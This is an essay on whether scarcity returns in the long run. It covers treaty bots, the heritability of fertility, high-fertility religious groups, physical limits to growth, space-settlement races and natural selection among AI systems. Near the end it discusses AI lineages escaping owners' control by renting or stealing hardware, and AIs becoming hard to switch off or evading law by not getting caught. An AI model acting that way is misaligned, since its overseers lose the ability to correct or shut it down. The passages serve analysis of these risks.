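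Bostrom and Shulman suggest a related device, the "treaty bot", an AI built to carry out an agreement permanently. Two rivals could build one together, but the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other could not detect. The less skilled side could instead design the bot and have the more skilled side inspect it, which would prevent the trick, but only if the less skilled side could build a capable enough bot. Treaty bots would also be more useful for enforcing bargains than for reaching them, since rivals might still disagree about how many copies each could have.

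Members would need to detect breaches quickly. If a country secretly allowed copying and its digital population doubled every month, it would have 64 times as many minds after six months. With inspections every two weeks, its population would have grown by no more than about 40% when the breach was discovered. The other members could probably contain a rival of that size if they had already agreed how to respond. Slow growth in hardware would give them more time.

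Countries outside the treaty could cause the same trouble as members that cheat. Shulman expects that a country with unrestricted superorganisms might gain such a lead that others would have to drop their own rules or face conquest. Strong defences would reduce the number of countries that must join, as Wei Dai pointed out in the discussion of *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*. If attackers have the advantage, every country able to build large amounts of hardware must be a member. A treaty could therefore serve the same purpose as a singleton, without a central government, if defence is strong or inspection is fast. Otherwise, it would need the power to coerce outsiders, which would make it little different from a singleton.

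A single authority might also arise before anyone negotiates a treaty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if there is a serious possibility that the first project to build AGI will grow into a world government, a government should lead that project, because companies have neither designed nor tested their governance for political power. An AGI built by a company might by default follow its chief executive, and that unelected person could then decide who may reproduce.

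## Whether low human fertility will last

A limit on births matters only where people would otherwise have more children than the economy can support. Digital minds could reach that point within months through copying, but human birth rates are now falling almost everywhere. The slow return to scarcity that Darwin and Hanson described would require people from larger families to have more children themselves, and this tendency would have to be strong enough to outweigh whatever is lowering birth rates. Demographers can measure both effects, but they disagree about which will be stronger.

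The United Nations estimates that women had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and about 2.25 in 2024. The American Academy of Actuaries puts replacement fertility for the whole world at around 2.3, because more children die young in poor countries than in rich ones. By that measure the world is already close to replacement. Population is still growing because the generation now having children is larger than the generations now dying. In 2024 the United Nations projected that population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, whereas in 2017 it had expected growth to continue past 2100. Fertility in the European Union is below 1.4, and in South Korea it was about 0.75 in 2024.

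According to IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna, more developed countries now tend to have lower fertility, and fertility in the Nordic countries has fallen unexpectedly steeply. These declines have weakened demographers' earlier hope that fertility would recover in the most developed countries. They had pointed to the Nordic countries, where most mothers work and fertility was close to two children per woman. There is also no obvious reason for fertility to settle at the replacement level. In *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, Weil (2024) disputes both that it will and that it should.

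### How far family size runs in families

People from large families have only slightly more children than other people. Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, compared the number of siblings and the number of children of people aged 40 and over in 28 countries. The median correlation was 0.14, so the number of siblings people have accounts for about 2% of the variation in how many children they have. In the largest group of surveys, people with no siblings had an average of 1.50 children, and people with five or more siblings had 2.23. Each extra sibling was associated with about 4% more children, or 3% after Murphy adjusted for education and, in some surveys, religious attendance.

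The link between the family sizes of parents and their children is mostly modern. Among English mothers and daughters between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, the correlation was only 0.02. It strengthened as birth rates fell, then levelled off in the most recent generations Murphy studied. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that, after allowing for social and economic differences, the link was half as strong among Frenchwomen born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

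Researchers use twins to separate the effects of genes and upbringing. If identical twins resemble each other in family size more than fraternal twins do, genes probably explain the difference. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) collects studies that mostly estimate heritability, the share of variation due to genes, at between 0.2 and 0.4 in modern populations. Shared upbringing usually explained less of the variation. For Danish women, heritability was near zero before the demographic transition and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it.

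That pattern fits Darwin's argument that the wish for children matters most once contraception is easy. But if heritability can rise from zero to 0.4 within a few decades, it can presumably change again, and different genes may matter in a later environment.

Selection favours larger families in modern conditions, though it is still unclear how strongly. Small families do not seem to gain more descendants in the long run by raising more successful children. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, found that the descendants of small families in Sweden had a higher social position but were fewer. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of the field, also found no evidence that small families make up the difference in later generations.

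### Adding heritability to the projections

For countries that have completed the demographic transition, the United Nations assumes that fertility fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how fast a trait will change:

change in fertility per generation = h²(θ − f)

Here h² is heritability, f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average number of children in the family a child grows up in. θ is larger than f because it counts each family once for every child in it. If one woman has one child and another has three, f is 2 and θ is 2.5.

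Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by independent random events, for which θ is always one more than f. With their heritability of 0.3, selection therefore adds 0.3 children per woman each generation, whatever the starting fertility. A country at 1.5 children per woman would return to replacement in two generations.

"The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future" projects a median world fertility of 2.21 children per woman at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 under the United Nations method. European fertility rises to 2.46 in its projection. It projects a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100, instead of 11.3 billion, with less than a 5% chance that the population will stabilise by then.

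Fertility has not followed this projection so far. The equation adds about 0.1 children per woman per decade, but since the early 2010s fertility has fallen by more than that in the European Union, and from about 1.9 to 1.6 in the United States. One decade is too short to refute a theory about generations, and Collins and Page warned that cultural change might delay the recovery. But the decline does show that other forces can easily outweigh selection of the strength they assumed.

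That strength may also be too high. Murphy's figure of 4% more children per sibling amounts to 0.08 of a child for someone who would otherwise have two. If the average child comes from a family with one more child than the average woman has, as in the Poisson case, fertility should rise by about 0.08 per generation, roughly a quarter of the assumed rate. A country at 1.5 would then need seven or eight generations to reach replacement, even if nothing else lowered its fertility. This calculation is rough, but it uses the observed resemblance between relatives, whether that comes from genes or upbringing.

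The Institute for Family Studies' *Will evolution undo the demographic transition* called the projection "permeated with strong assumptions" but said it made a rebound highly plausible. In a later exchange on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, one of the two authors accepted that whether fertility will rebound above replacement is a fair question. The paper's more modest claim, that heritability works against the decline and that forecasters should account for it, is much harder to dispute. Burger and DeLong (2016) had made a similar point in *What if fertility decline is not permanent?*, calling the assumption that the decline is irreversible "highly suspect" on evolutionary grounds.

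### Whether new ways of life can keep fertility low

Bostrom doubted that modern life would stay the same long enough for selection to keep favouring one trait. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models this competition between social change and selection. In the model, people inherit a preference for a way of life with few or many children, but can adopt one only after seeing others live that way. At the start, 80% of the population would prefer the low-fertility life but have never encountered it. Once it appears, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. People who prefer large families then have more children than everyone else, and their descendants gradually become the majority.

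In a second version, new lifestyles keep appearing. Someone whose parents resisted one lifestyle may be drawn to the next. Children therefore resemble their parents less, and fertility can stay low as long as new lifestyles keep coming. Kolk and colleagues concluded that the correlation between parents' and children's family sizes will raise fertility over time, but that a rapid supply of new lifestyles could offset this.

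Many new influences lowered fertility in the twentieth century, including the pill, mass higher education and careers for women. Collins and Page grant that more may follow, and suggest virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together. They also give a reason to doubt that each will lower fertility as much as the last. Women in rich countries already control their fertility almost completely and work nearly as much as men, so those who still have large families have already resisted these influences, and a new one would have to lower fertility in a different way.

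### Why inheritance does not guarantee growth

In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) dispute that selection for high fertility must lead to population growth. They argue that a population can shrink indefinitely even if high-fertility parents tend to have high-fertility children.

Their model counts only women, so that one daughter per woman is replacement. High-fertility women have F daughters each, where F is above one, and a share p of those daughters also become high-fertility women. The rest join a low-fertility group that cannot sustain its own numbers. If nobody moves in the other direction, the high-fertility group shrinks whenever

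p × F < 1

and the whole population eventually shrinks with it. A group whose women have 1.5 daughters each, a little over three children, must keep at least two-thirds of them.

Arenberg and colleagues also model a population in which daughters can move between the high- and low-fertility groups in either direction. High-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters, and 80% of those daughters also have high fertility. Low-fertility women have an average of 0.33 daughters, and 75% of those daughters also have low fertility. The high-fertility group eventually makes up about three-quarters of the population, yet the total still falls by around 1.3% per generation. A survey of this population would find a strong correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility, the same kind of evidence that others have taken as a sign of future growth.

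The mathematics is right, but the example is close to the line between decline and growth. If 82% of the daughters of high-fertility mothers took after them instead of 80%, the population would grow. The model therefore shows that a correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility is not enough to ensure growth. The outcome depends on fertility and retention, which researchers have to measure.

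Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had borne by age 30 fell across cohorts born between the early 1950s and the late 1980s in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, and fertility fell in every group. In the United States, completed fertility fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, among both the religious and the non-religious. The share of Americans who called themselves religious also dropped, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, so religious groups were not keeping all their members.

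This is good evidence that high fertility rarely survives modernisation in large, open populations, but weaker evidence about the future of small, closed ones. A category such as "rural Muslim women in southern India with some education" is not a community with rules about whom its children may marry. Darwin's argument requires only one group whose children stay in it and continue to have large families, and such a group could be too small to show up in national surveys.

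In *With a Whimper*, Spears and Geruso (2023) argue that if no such group appears, fertility rates already normal in much of the world would shrink humanity faster, and to lower numbers, than most people realise. At 1.5 children per woman and a replacement level of 2.1, each generation is 29% smaller than the one before, and ten generations would reduce 10 billion people to about 350 million. They worry that a population that small could be wiped out by a threat that a larger one would survive.

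*After the Spike* (2025) reports that since 1950, average lifetime births have fallen below 1.9 per woman in 26 countries, and none has returned to replacement level. This is strong evidence against a quick rebound but weaker evidence against a slow one, since most of these countries have been below 1.9 for no more than two or three generations.

Recent work on the other side accounts for imperfect retention. Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026) quotes a paper by Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa, who fitted a model of cultural transmission to American and world data. In models of this type, parents choose how hard to work at passing on their way of life. Minority parents have more reason to make the effort, because children left to the influence of wider society will probably absorb the majority's values. Galiani and Sosa find that groups with high fertility and high retention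 become a larger share of the population until the total population grows, with religious communities leading the growth. Their disagreement with Arenberg and colleagues is therefore about measurements, chiefly whether such groups will keep having large families once the groups are no longer small.

### The Amish, the Hutterites and the Haredim

Three religious groups come up constantly in this debate, and their histories differ.

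The Amish, who limit their use of modern technology, grew from roughly 5,000 people in the United States in 1900 to about 400,000 in North America in 2024, or about 3.5% a year. Almost all of that growth came from births, since few outsiders join. At the same rate, they would equal the present population of the United States in a little under two centuries. Amish women have around six children on average, and about 85% of those children join the church as adults. With retention that high, fertility would have to fall below 2.5 children per woman before the Amish stopped growing. There are some signs that families are smaller where men have left farming for wage work, as most men in the larger settlements now have.

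The Hutterites are communal farmers whose colonies own almost everything. Between the middle and the end of the twentieth century, their fertility fell by roughly half from the nine children per woman that Bostrom cited, as women married later and more of them limited their families. Family size ran strongly in Hutterite families. Murphy cites correlations in family size between couples and their children of 0.31 for sons and 0.23 for daughters, well above the modern median. Inheritance determined which Hutterites had larger families, but fertility still fell across the whole group.

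Haredi Jews are the most important case for forecasting, because many of them live in cities and they already make up about 14% of Israel's population. Their numbers grow by about 4% a year. Their fertility was around 7.5 children per woman in the early 2000s and is now about 6.5. Part of the fall followed cuts in child allowances, which suggests that their family size depends on money as well as belief. Their fertility could fall by half and their population would still grow, provided that most of their children remain Haredi.

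Colleran points to isolation as one reason Anabaptist groups such as the Amish have resisted the wider decline in fertility. If everyone a young woman knows has a large family, her neighbours give her much the same advice as her mother. Isolation is easier for a few hundred thousand people than for a hundred million, who would have to run hospitals, universities and an army, or depend on outsiders who did. The comparison with the Hutterites suggests that even isolation may not be enough to keep fertility high.

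### A small group and a shrinking majority

Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the population and grows by 2% a year while everyone else declines by 0.5% a year. With 30 years between generations, those rates correspond to about 3.8 and 1.8 children per woman. The group starts out outnumbered 999 to one and gains 2.5% a year on the majority, so the two are equal after

ln(999) / 0.025 ≈ 276 years

If the world started with 8 billion people, its population would fall to about 3.3 billion after 220 years, recover to 4 billion by the time the two groups were equal in size, and pass 8 billion again only after about 335 years. Any return to scarcity by this route would therefore come after more than two centuries of population decline.

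If 20% of each generation leaves the group, its growth drops from 2% to about 1.26% a year, and it takes roughly 390 years to match the majority in size. This estimate doesn't add the people who leave to the majority. If they join it and have as many children as its other members, they slow its decline, and the group takes about 425 years to match it.

If 45% of each generation leaves, the group stops growing. Its members have 1.8 times as many children as they need for replacement, but only 55% of those children stay, and 1.8 × 0.55 is about one. The group's share of the population rises as the majority shrinks, but never reaches half. Eventually the people who leave the group offset the majority's losses, and the world population levels off at around 40 million, with a fifth in the group.

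Falling fertility has the same effect as falling retention. A group that loses 20% of its children stops growing when its women have 2.6 children each. Hutterite fertility fell by more than the difference between 3.8 and 2.6 in about two generations. For the minority to take over, both its fertility and its retention must stay high for about ten generations, unless other groups take its place.

### What would settle it, and what could change the sums

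By about 2060, it should be clearer whether selection works as fast as Collins and Page assumed, adding 0.1 children per woman per decade. If it does, lifetime births should be rising among women whose families have lived for generations in countries that completed the transition early, without new subsidies to explain the rise. If no country shows such a rise, selection is either much weaker than they assumed or outweighed by cultural change. A slow rebound would still be possible, because selection that adds 0.08 children per generation would add less than 0.03 per decade, far too little to detect against ordinary swings in the birth rate.

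An earlier test is possible in Israel. If Haredi women still have five or six children when their community is a quarter or a third of the country, and most of those children stay in it, then size and city life are not the obstacles sceptics expect. A fall in fertility like that of the Hutterites would be strong evidence for Arenberg and colleagues' argument, as would a continued weakening of the link between parents' and children's family size, as in France. The most useful figures would be fertility and retention for the same group over several decades, because each is easy to misread without the other.

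Longer lives would change population size more than its long-term trend. If people lived to 160 instead of 80 but had the same number of children at the same ages, the population would end up about twice as large as otherwise, then resume its decline at the old rate. Even if nobody died, a population in which each couple had one child would only approach twice its original size, because each generation would be half as large as the last. Later childbearing would slow population change. With 60 years between generations instead of 30, the group in the example would take about 550 years to catch up. But people who stayed fertile for centuries might have a second or third family, and those who wanted to would leave many more descendants.

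Medicine may also have to make up for declining biological fertility. Aitken (2024), in *Population decline*, attributes falling birth rates to biological as well as social and economic causes. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, argue that the ability to conceive is already deteriorating because modern conditions no longer weed out mutations that impair it, and that people will rely more on assisted reproduction. If they are right, a group that rejects such technology could grow more slowly even if its members want as many children as ever.

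Artificial wombs would remove that obstacle, along with the physical burden of pregnancy. They would probably do little for couples who stop at one child because of the time and money it takes to raise a second. They would mainly affect people who already want very large families. A group that had 20 children per woman and kept 85% of them would grow by about 7% a year, going from 0.1% of the population to half in a little over 90 years. Two parents would struggle to raise twenty children, but a sect or government could raise them in institutions. Its growth would then depend on what it could afford instead of on how many children its members wanted.

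## Whether output can keep growing faster than population

The number of children a sect or government can afford to raise depends on how fast the economy grows. Darwin, Bostrom and Hanson all assume that output cannot forever grow faster than the population of the most fertile groups, because the matter and energy within reach are finite. The arithmetic is simple, but critics doubt that economic value depends on matter in the way the argument requires.

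### The arithmetic of long growth

In *Limits to Growth*, Hanson (2009) starts from a world economy that doubles about every fifteen years. Ten thousand years at that rate is 667 doublings, which would multiply output by about 10^200. Our galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years, has about 10^70 atoms. Even if people could use all of them, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's average standard of living. Slower growth would only delay the problem, since an economy that doubled once a century would still grow by a factor of about 10^3010 in a million years.

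Errors in the inputs hardly matter. If the galaxy had a trillion times as many atoms, growth could continue for only 40 more doublings, or 600 years.

Karnofsky (2021), in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, considers an economy that grows 2% a year. After 8,200 years it would equal about three of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy, and nothing can cross the galaxy in that time.

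The physicist Thomas Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, calculates how long energy use could keep growing. People now use about 18 terawatts, and he assumes growth of 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. Waste heat would become a problem even with a perfect source of energy, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. In roughly 400 years, this heat would match what the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and soon afterwards the surface would be hot enough to boil water. Moving industry into space would avoid that, but after about another 900 years energy use would exceed the Sun's entire output.

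Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) reports similar results for computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that if computing power kept doubling every two years, a one-kilogram computer would reach its theoretical maximum within 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that even a civilisation expanding through space at the speed of light could not keep up that pace for more than 600 years.

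| What grows | Assumed growth | Limit | Years until the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | All sunlight reaching the earth | 400 |
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | The Sun's whole output | 1,300 |
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | All stars in the galaxy | 2,400 |
| Computing | Doubling every 2 years | Theoretical maximum for one kilogram | 250 |
| Computing | Doubling every 2 years | Any civilisation expanding at light speed | 600 |
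| World economy | Doubling every 15 years | One person at today's living standard per atom | 3,000 |
| World economy | 2% a year | About three of today's world economies per atom | 8,200 |

None of these dates is a forecast. Murphy thinks energy use will probably peak within decades, as fossil fuels run down. But the sunlight reaching the earth carries nearly 10,000 times the power people now use, so a peak that early would result more from cost and politics than from physics. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s but only about 3.5% half a century later, so the fastest growth may already be over. Growth might instead speed up. If the economy doubled every 15 days, as Hanson has projected, his 667 doublings would take only 27 years, and the economy would approach its physical limits within the lifetimes of people already born.

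### Whether value needs matter

Hanson once said that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. Caplan's case in Econlib for endless growth in virtual goods relies on a similar idea, that economics is about value, not matter. When Hanson replied with the figures above, Caplan imagined a universe with one inhabitant and an excellent virtual-reality machine, where anything the inhabitant thinks of happens. In Econlib's *Robins Atoms* (2009), he asks why that person's standard of living is not infinitely higher than ours.

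Hanson responds with a hypothetical gamble. If a person's satisfaction rises with the square root of income, someone living at subsistence would turn down a guaranteed twentyfold rise, to today's world average, for a 1 in 10^69 chance of an income 10^140 times subsistence. Hanson doubts that any experience could be good enough for a person to choose that gamble.

His example depends heavily on the assumption that satisfaction rises with the square root of income. Economists often assume instead that it rises with the logarithm, which makes the gain from the enormous income only about 108 times the gain from the twentyfold rise. The person would then take the gamble at any odds better than 1 in 108. That choice is not absurd when the prize is a godlike life, so the example does not rule out incomes of that size.

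Karnofsky tests whether growth of 2% a year could continue by imagining an extreme case. The best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy becomes a person enjoying a full year of such seconds. After about 9,000 years, 2% growth would require more than all that value. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150 years, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better. He accepts that this is possible in theory, but he expects that anyone who learned to arrange matter so well would quickly get close to the best possible arrangement, instead of improving it by 2% a year for thousands of years.

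Murphy considers an economy that keeps growing tenfold per century after physical resources, which then make up half of it, stop growing. Their share falls to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two, so food and energy become almost free even though everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. One person could then buy the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that necessities will keep some minimum share of spending, and that total output will stop growing once they reach it.

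The last step does not follow. Suppose people always spend a quarter of their income on a fixed quantity of physical goods, while everything else grows by 2% a year and becomes cheaper in proportion. Real output still grows by about 1.5% a year. Growth stops only if there is a limit to how much those other goods can improve, and Caplan disputes that there is one.

However, scarcity can return even if Caplan is right about value. His imaginary universe has only one inhabitant, and every additional mind needs some matter and energy to run. A reader replied to him on Econlib that computers can run either more minds or better worlds for existing minds, which is the Malthusian trade-off. If population keeps growing, a growing share of the hardware goes to running minds. Those minds would be at subsistence, though they might still live in simulated palaces if scenery takes little computing.

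### Unknown states, photons and new universes

In 2009, the philosopher Toby Ord raised another objection to Hanson's argument. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states, so one state would be the best, and its value would be the limit for that region. But that limit might be extremely high, and nobody knows how fast it rises with the size of the region. Ord added that some arrangements of matter might have infinite value.

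The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region with a given energy can contain. Under this bound, the galaxy could store about 4 × 10^106 bits. Even if each bit were worth as much as today's world economy, growth of 2% a year would reach the limit in about 12,400 years. But a store of n bits has 2^n possible states. If those states could be ranked so that each was slightly better than the one before, value could double about 4 × 10^106 times, and growth could continue after the stars had burned out. A finite number of states therefore does not by itself stop growth within any period that matters here.

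Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the upper limit of value?*, add that only physical beings can value anything, and that their brains are finite too. They conclude that value has an upper limit unless current physics is wrong "in fairly fundamental ways". Their limit on value in the broadest sense is far higher than their limit on economic growth.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo accepted Hanson's general argument but thought counting atoms was the wrong way to measure the available room. He proposed storing minds in photons and using electrons and positrons to process the information. He estimated that a photon could hold 10^30 bits, and that converting all the Sun's protons and neutrons into photons would make room for 10^97 bits. Nobody knows how to break up protons in this way, and it may be impossible. He also seems to have counted one bit for each distinguishable frequency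 of a photon, but a choice among 10^30 frequencies stores only about 100 bits.

Even Szabo's figure of 10^97 bits would not postpone the limit for long. The solar system has about 10^57 atoms, so his figure is 10^40 times as much as one bit per atom. Growth by that factor takes 133 doublings, which is about 2,000 years for an economy that doubles every fifteen years and about 11 years for a population of digital minds that doubles every month. Szabo conceded that population would eventually catch up if competition to reproduce continued.

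New physics could overturn all these limits. One reader who replied to *The Upper Limit of Value*, which summarises the case for a finite limit, put the chance that we are wrong about physics being finite at more than one in a thousand. A civilisation might, for instance, learn to create new universes. This would preserve abundance only if people could move into them and if the number of universes grew as fast as the population, doubling every century if the population did. That might be possible if each universe could be used to make others, but nobody knows whether even one can be made.

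### Why space does not remove the limit

Without new universes, a growing civilisation must spread through this one, and the speed of light limits how fast it can do so. If settlers leave the earth in all directions at a fixed speed v, then after t years they have reached a sphere of radius vt. If matter is spread evenly, the resources within reach are

R = k(vt)^3

where k depends on the density of matter. The growth rate of R is 3/t, so it falls steadily as the sphere expands.

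| Years since departure | Growth of resources per year | Years until they next double |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 |
| 300 | 1% | 78 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 260,000 |

The growth rate of reachable matter does not depend on the ships' speed, v. Ships that travel twice as fast reach eight times as much matter by any given date, but a population growing by 1% a year uses up that advantage in about 208 years.

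If the population grows by 1% a year from the day of departure, resources per person rise for the first 300 years and then fall. After 1,000 years they are about a thirtieth of their peak level. Better technology could offset this decline by getting more out of each atom, until it reaches the limits described above.

Matter is spread unevenly. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so settlers find little at first. Most of the galaxy's stars lie in a disc roughly a thousand light years thick. Once settlers reach its upper and lower edges, they can spread only sideways, and the growth rate drops to about 2/t. Beyond the galaxy there is very little matter for long distances. Matter is more even on the largest scales, but the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Resources would grow faster than 3/t for a time if settlers reached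 a dense cluster. The 3/t rule also describes the total stock of matter. If settlers burn fuel as soon as they reach it, the supply of fresh fuel depends on the surface area of the sphere and grows at only 2/t.

### The race to settle

Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that competition would make the settlers at the edge of the sphere spend everything on moving faster, so they would not be rich even though they always have untouched resources ahead of them. In his model, settlers send "seeds", craft that can build a colony, to "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows until it can launch its own seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land there keeps it.

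Suppose seeds travel 10 light years at half the speed of light, and each colony grows for 30 years before launching more. Each trip takes 20 years, so these settlers advance 10 light years every 50 years. A rival group whose colonies wait only 20 years advances the same distance every 40 years. After 10,000 years the rival group is 500 light years ahead and has taken the best oases along the way, and the slower group is no longer at the frontier.

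At the frontier, on average only one of the seeds from each oasis survives to found a new colony. If two survived, some of their descendants could travel faster, though they would lose more seeds, and they would take the lead. Colonies would therefore spend far more resources on tougher seeds. If one seed in a trillion survives the journey, halving the rate of loss per light year raises survival to one in a million, so it is worth using up to a million times the resources per seed.

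In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that this race would select people who spend very little on luxuries, take great risks, and ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. He adds that they could still find value and happiness in such lives.

Even luxuries that delay a colony's launch only briefly would be a handicap. If the colony's capital doubles every year, devoting nine-tenths of it to comfortable lives delays the launch by about 3.3 years. In the example above, a group that waits 33.3 years instead of 30 advances about 6% more slowly and falls more than 120 light years behind over 10,000 years.

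In Hanson's 1998 account, the settlers use up everything that supports fast growth, leave slower resources mostly untouched, and move on, so the region resembles a forest after a fire. In his 2008 account, even a few colonists who stay behind at scattered oases can repopulate the region in a relatively short time. The race selects only weakly against leaving a few people behind, so the way of life of those who stay may be almost arbitrary.

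Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself using far fewer resources than an invasion would take. Colonists who stayed behind and limited their numbers could therefore remain rich indefinitely, even though settlers at the frontier put nearly all their resources into the race. If invasion took few resources, those who stayed would have to spend their wealth on defence, and the race would favour strong attackers as well as fast travellers.

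The race depends more on property rights than on defence. If someone could own an oasis before reaching it, settlers would not need to hurry. Hanson doubted that anyone could enforce such ownership, because the resources needed to catch a settler who slips ahead grow roughly exponentially with the settler's lead. A central authority could prevent the race only by acting before the first fast settlers got away. Wei Dai asked in 1998 whether this pressure would affect large regions only at their borders, leaving their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for very long, but said someone would need to model it.

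Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving. Otherwise, richer settlers who left later in better craft could overtake the first ones.

The weakest assumption may be that each journey is short. Hanson's settlers travel in many short hops because long journeys destroy too many seeds, and these hops provide the many generations that selection needs. *Relativistic Colonization* discusses a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which a single solar system sends probes directly to every galaxy within reach, so settlement would take only a few generations. *Space races* suggests that competition within an expanding species might lead to different strategies in that case, and raises the question of whether even a very aggressive species would leave substantial resources to live on.

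Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, but he does not claim that the race is likely.

### What a limit on growth implies

Hanson concluded in 2009 that economic growth must fall below "feasible population growth rates" within the next million years. But people don't have to reproduce as fast as is feasible. Hanson put the world average in 2009 at twenty times subsistence. If population stopped growing when output did, a society at that level could stay there as long as its resources lasted.

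An Econlib reader objected at the time that Hanson treated income as the only limit on population, although people might settle on a population size they preferred and stay there. Physics can't rule this out, so Hanson needs another reason to expect population growth, such as the spread of high-fertility minorities or selection among machines.

Such growth could end abundance even if it were very slow. Suppose output per head starts at twenty times subsistence, technology and resources are constant, and population grows by 0.1% a year. In the Malthusian formula, if the weight of the fixed factor, b, is 1, output per head falls to subsistence after about 3,000 years. If b is 0.5, this takes about 6,000 years, and the population grows to 400 times its initial size.

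## Whether machine intelligences would evolve by natural selection

Limits to growth bring scarcity back only if population keeps growing after output stops growing. This could happen slowly among humans as high-fertility groups spread. It could take only years among machines if systems that make many copies of themselves displace those that make fewer. Whether they would is a question about natural selection, which can act on anything that meets a few general conditions.

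### What selection requires

The American biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for natural selection in 1970. The members of a population must differ, their descendants must resemble them, and the differences must affect how many descendants each member leaves. Types that leave more descendants then become more common, whether they are bacteria or computer programs.

AI systems appear to meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection. They vary because developers train many models and customers adapt them further. New models resemble earlier ones because they reuse those models' designs, data and sometimes outputs. Some models run in huge numbers while others go out of use. But each condition can hold strongly or weakly, and variation is the most doubtful one among machines.

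Genes vary because cells occasionally make mistakes when copying them. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 letters for DNA copying, which proofreading and repair reduce to 1 in 10 billion or less. Computers can copy files far more accurately by comparing checksums, short numbers that each depend on a whole file. If the checksums of the original and the copy differ, the computer can copy the file again. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged copy would pass about once in 10^77 attempts.

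Perfect copying would not stop selection immediately. If a thousand kinds of mind exist at the start, selection will continue until the kind that copies itself fastest has crowded out the others. Copying errors are also a minor source of variety in AI, which comes mostly from developers retraining models, users giving them different instructions, and systems with memories learning different things. An agent with firm goals has a reason to keep its copies' goals the same, but it will usually want them to learn, and learning may change those goals.

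An equation by the population geneticist George Price combines selection with changes made during copying:

change in the average trait = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)] / W

Here z measures how much of the trait a system has, w is the number of copies it leaves, W is the average of w, and d is the average change in the trait from a system to its copies. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. E(w × d), the average of w times d, accounts for changes in the trait during copying.

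Suppose half of all AI systems are grasping, meaning they acquire more computing than their work requires. Each grasping system leaves three copies and each of the others leaves two. If copying is exact, the grasping share rises from 50% to 60% in one round. If engineers retrain one in six of the grasping copies to stop grasping, the share stays at 50%. Engineers who control copying can therefore cancel selection, but they have to recognise the trait and correct it in every round.

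### The case that selection would take hold

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that a single lineage of AI systems would be enough to restart competition. He was responding to Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines technology so advanced that people can have almost anything they want immediately. The first AI system that can copy itself and keep its descendants' design stable founds a lineage. The lineage grows exponentially if copies appear faster than they disappear, and competition begins once it branches or meets another lineage.

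Entities with no interest in reproducing also face this competition, because they need the same space and energy. Schwitzgebel does not expect it to be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation and might favour minds with good taste or great benevolence. But a friendly population can still become crowded, and he doubts that Malthus will be "permanently wrong".

Schwitzgebel guesses that any future without such competition would be unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage could end it. This holds only if nobody can stop the lineage while it is small. If others already own nearly all the hardware, a new lineage must rent, earn or steal every machine it runs on. It will die out if each copy establishes fewer than one successor, on average, before the owners delete it. The longer the owners try to keep control, the more chances some lineage has to escape, so their control would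 have to be nearly perfect to last.

A lineage of machine minds could cause scarcity without evolving, because exact copies of a single contented and harmless mind could fill all the available hardware. Natural selection matters for the further claim that restraint in copying cannot last, because minds that choose to make few copies would become a shrinking share of the population.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition will shape AI more than its designers' intentions do, and that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught, so it will often earn less for its owner. An AI that its owner can easily do without is more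 likely to be switched off than one the owner's daily business depends on. Companies that insist on stricter rules and closer supervision fall behind rivals that do not.

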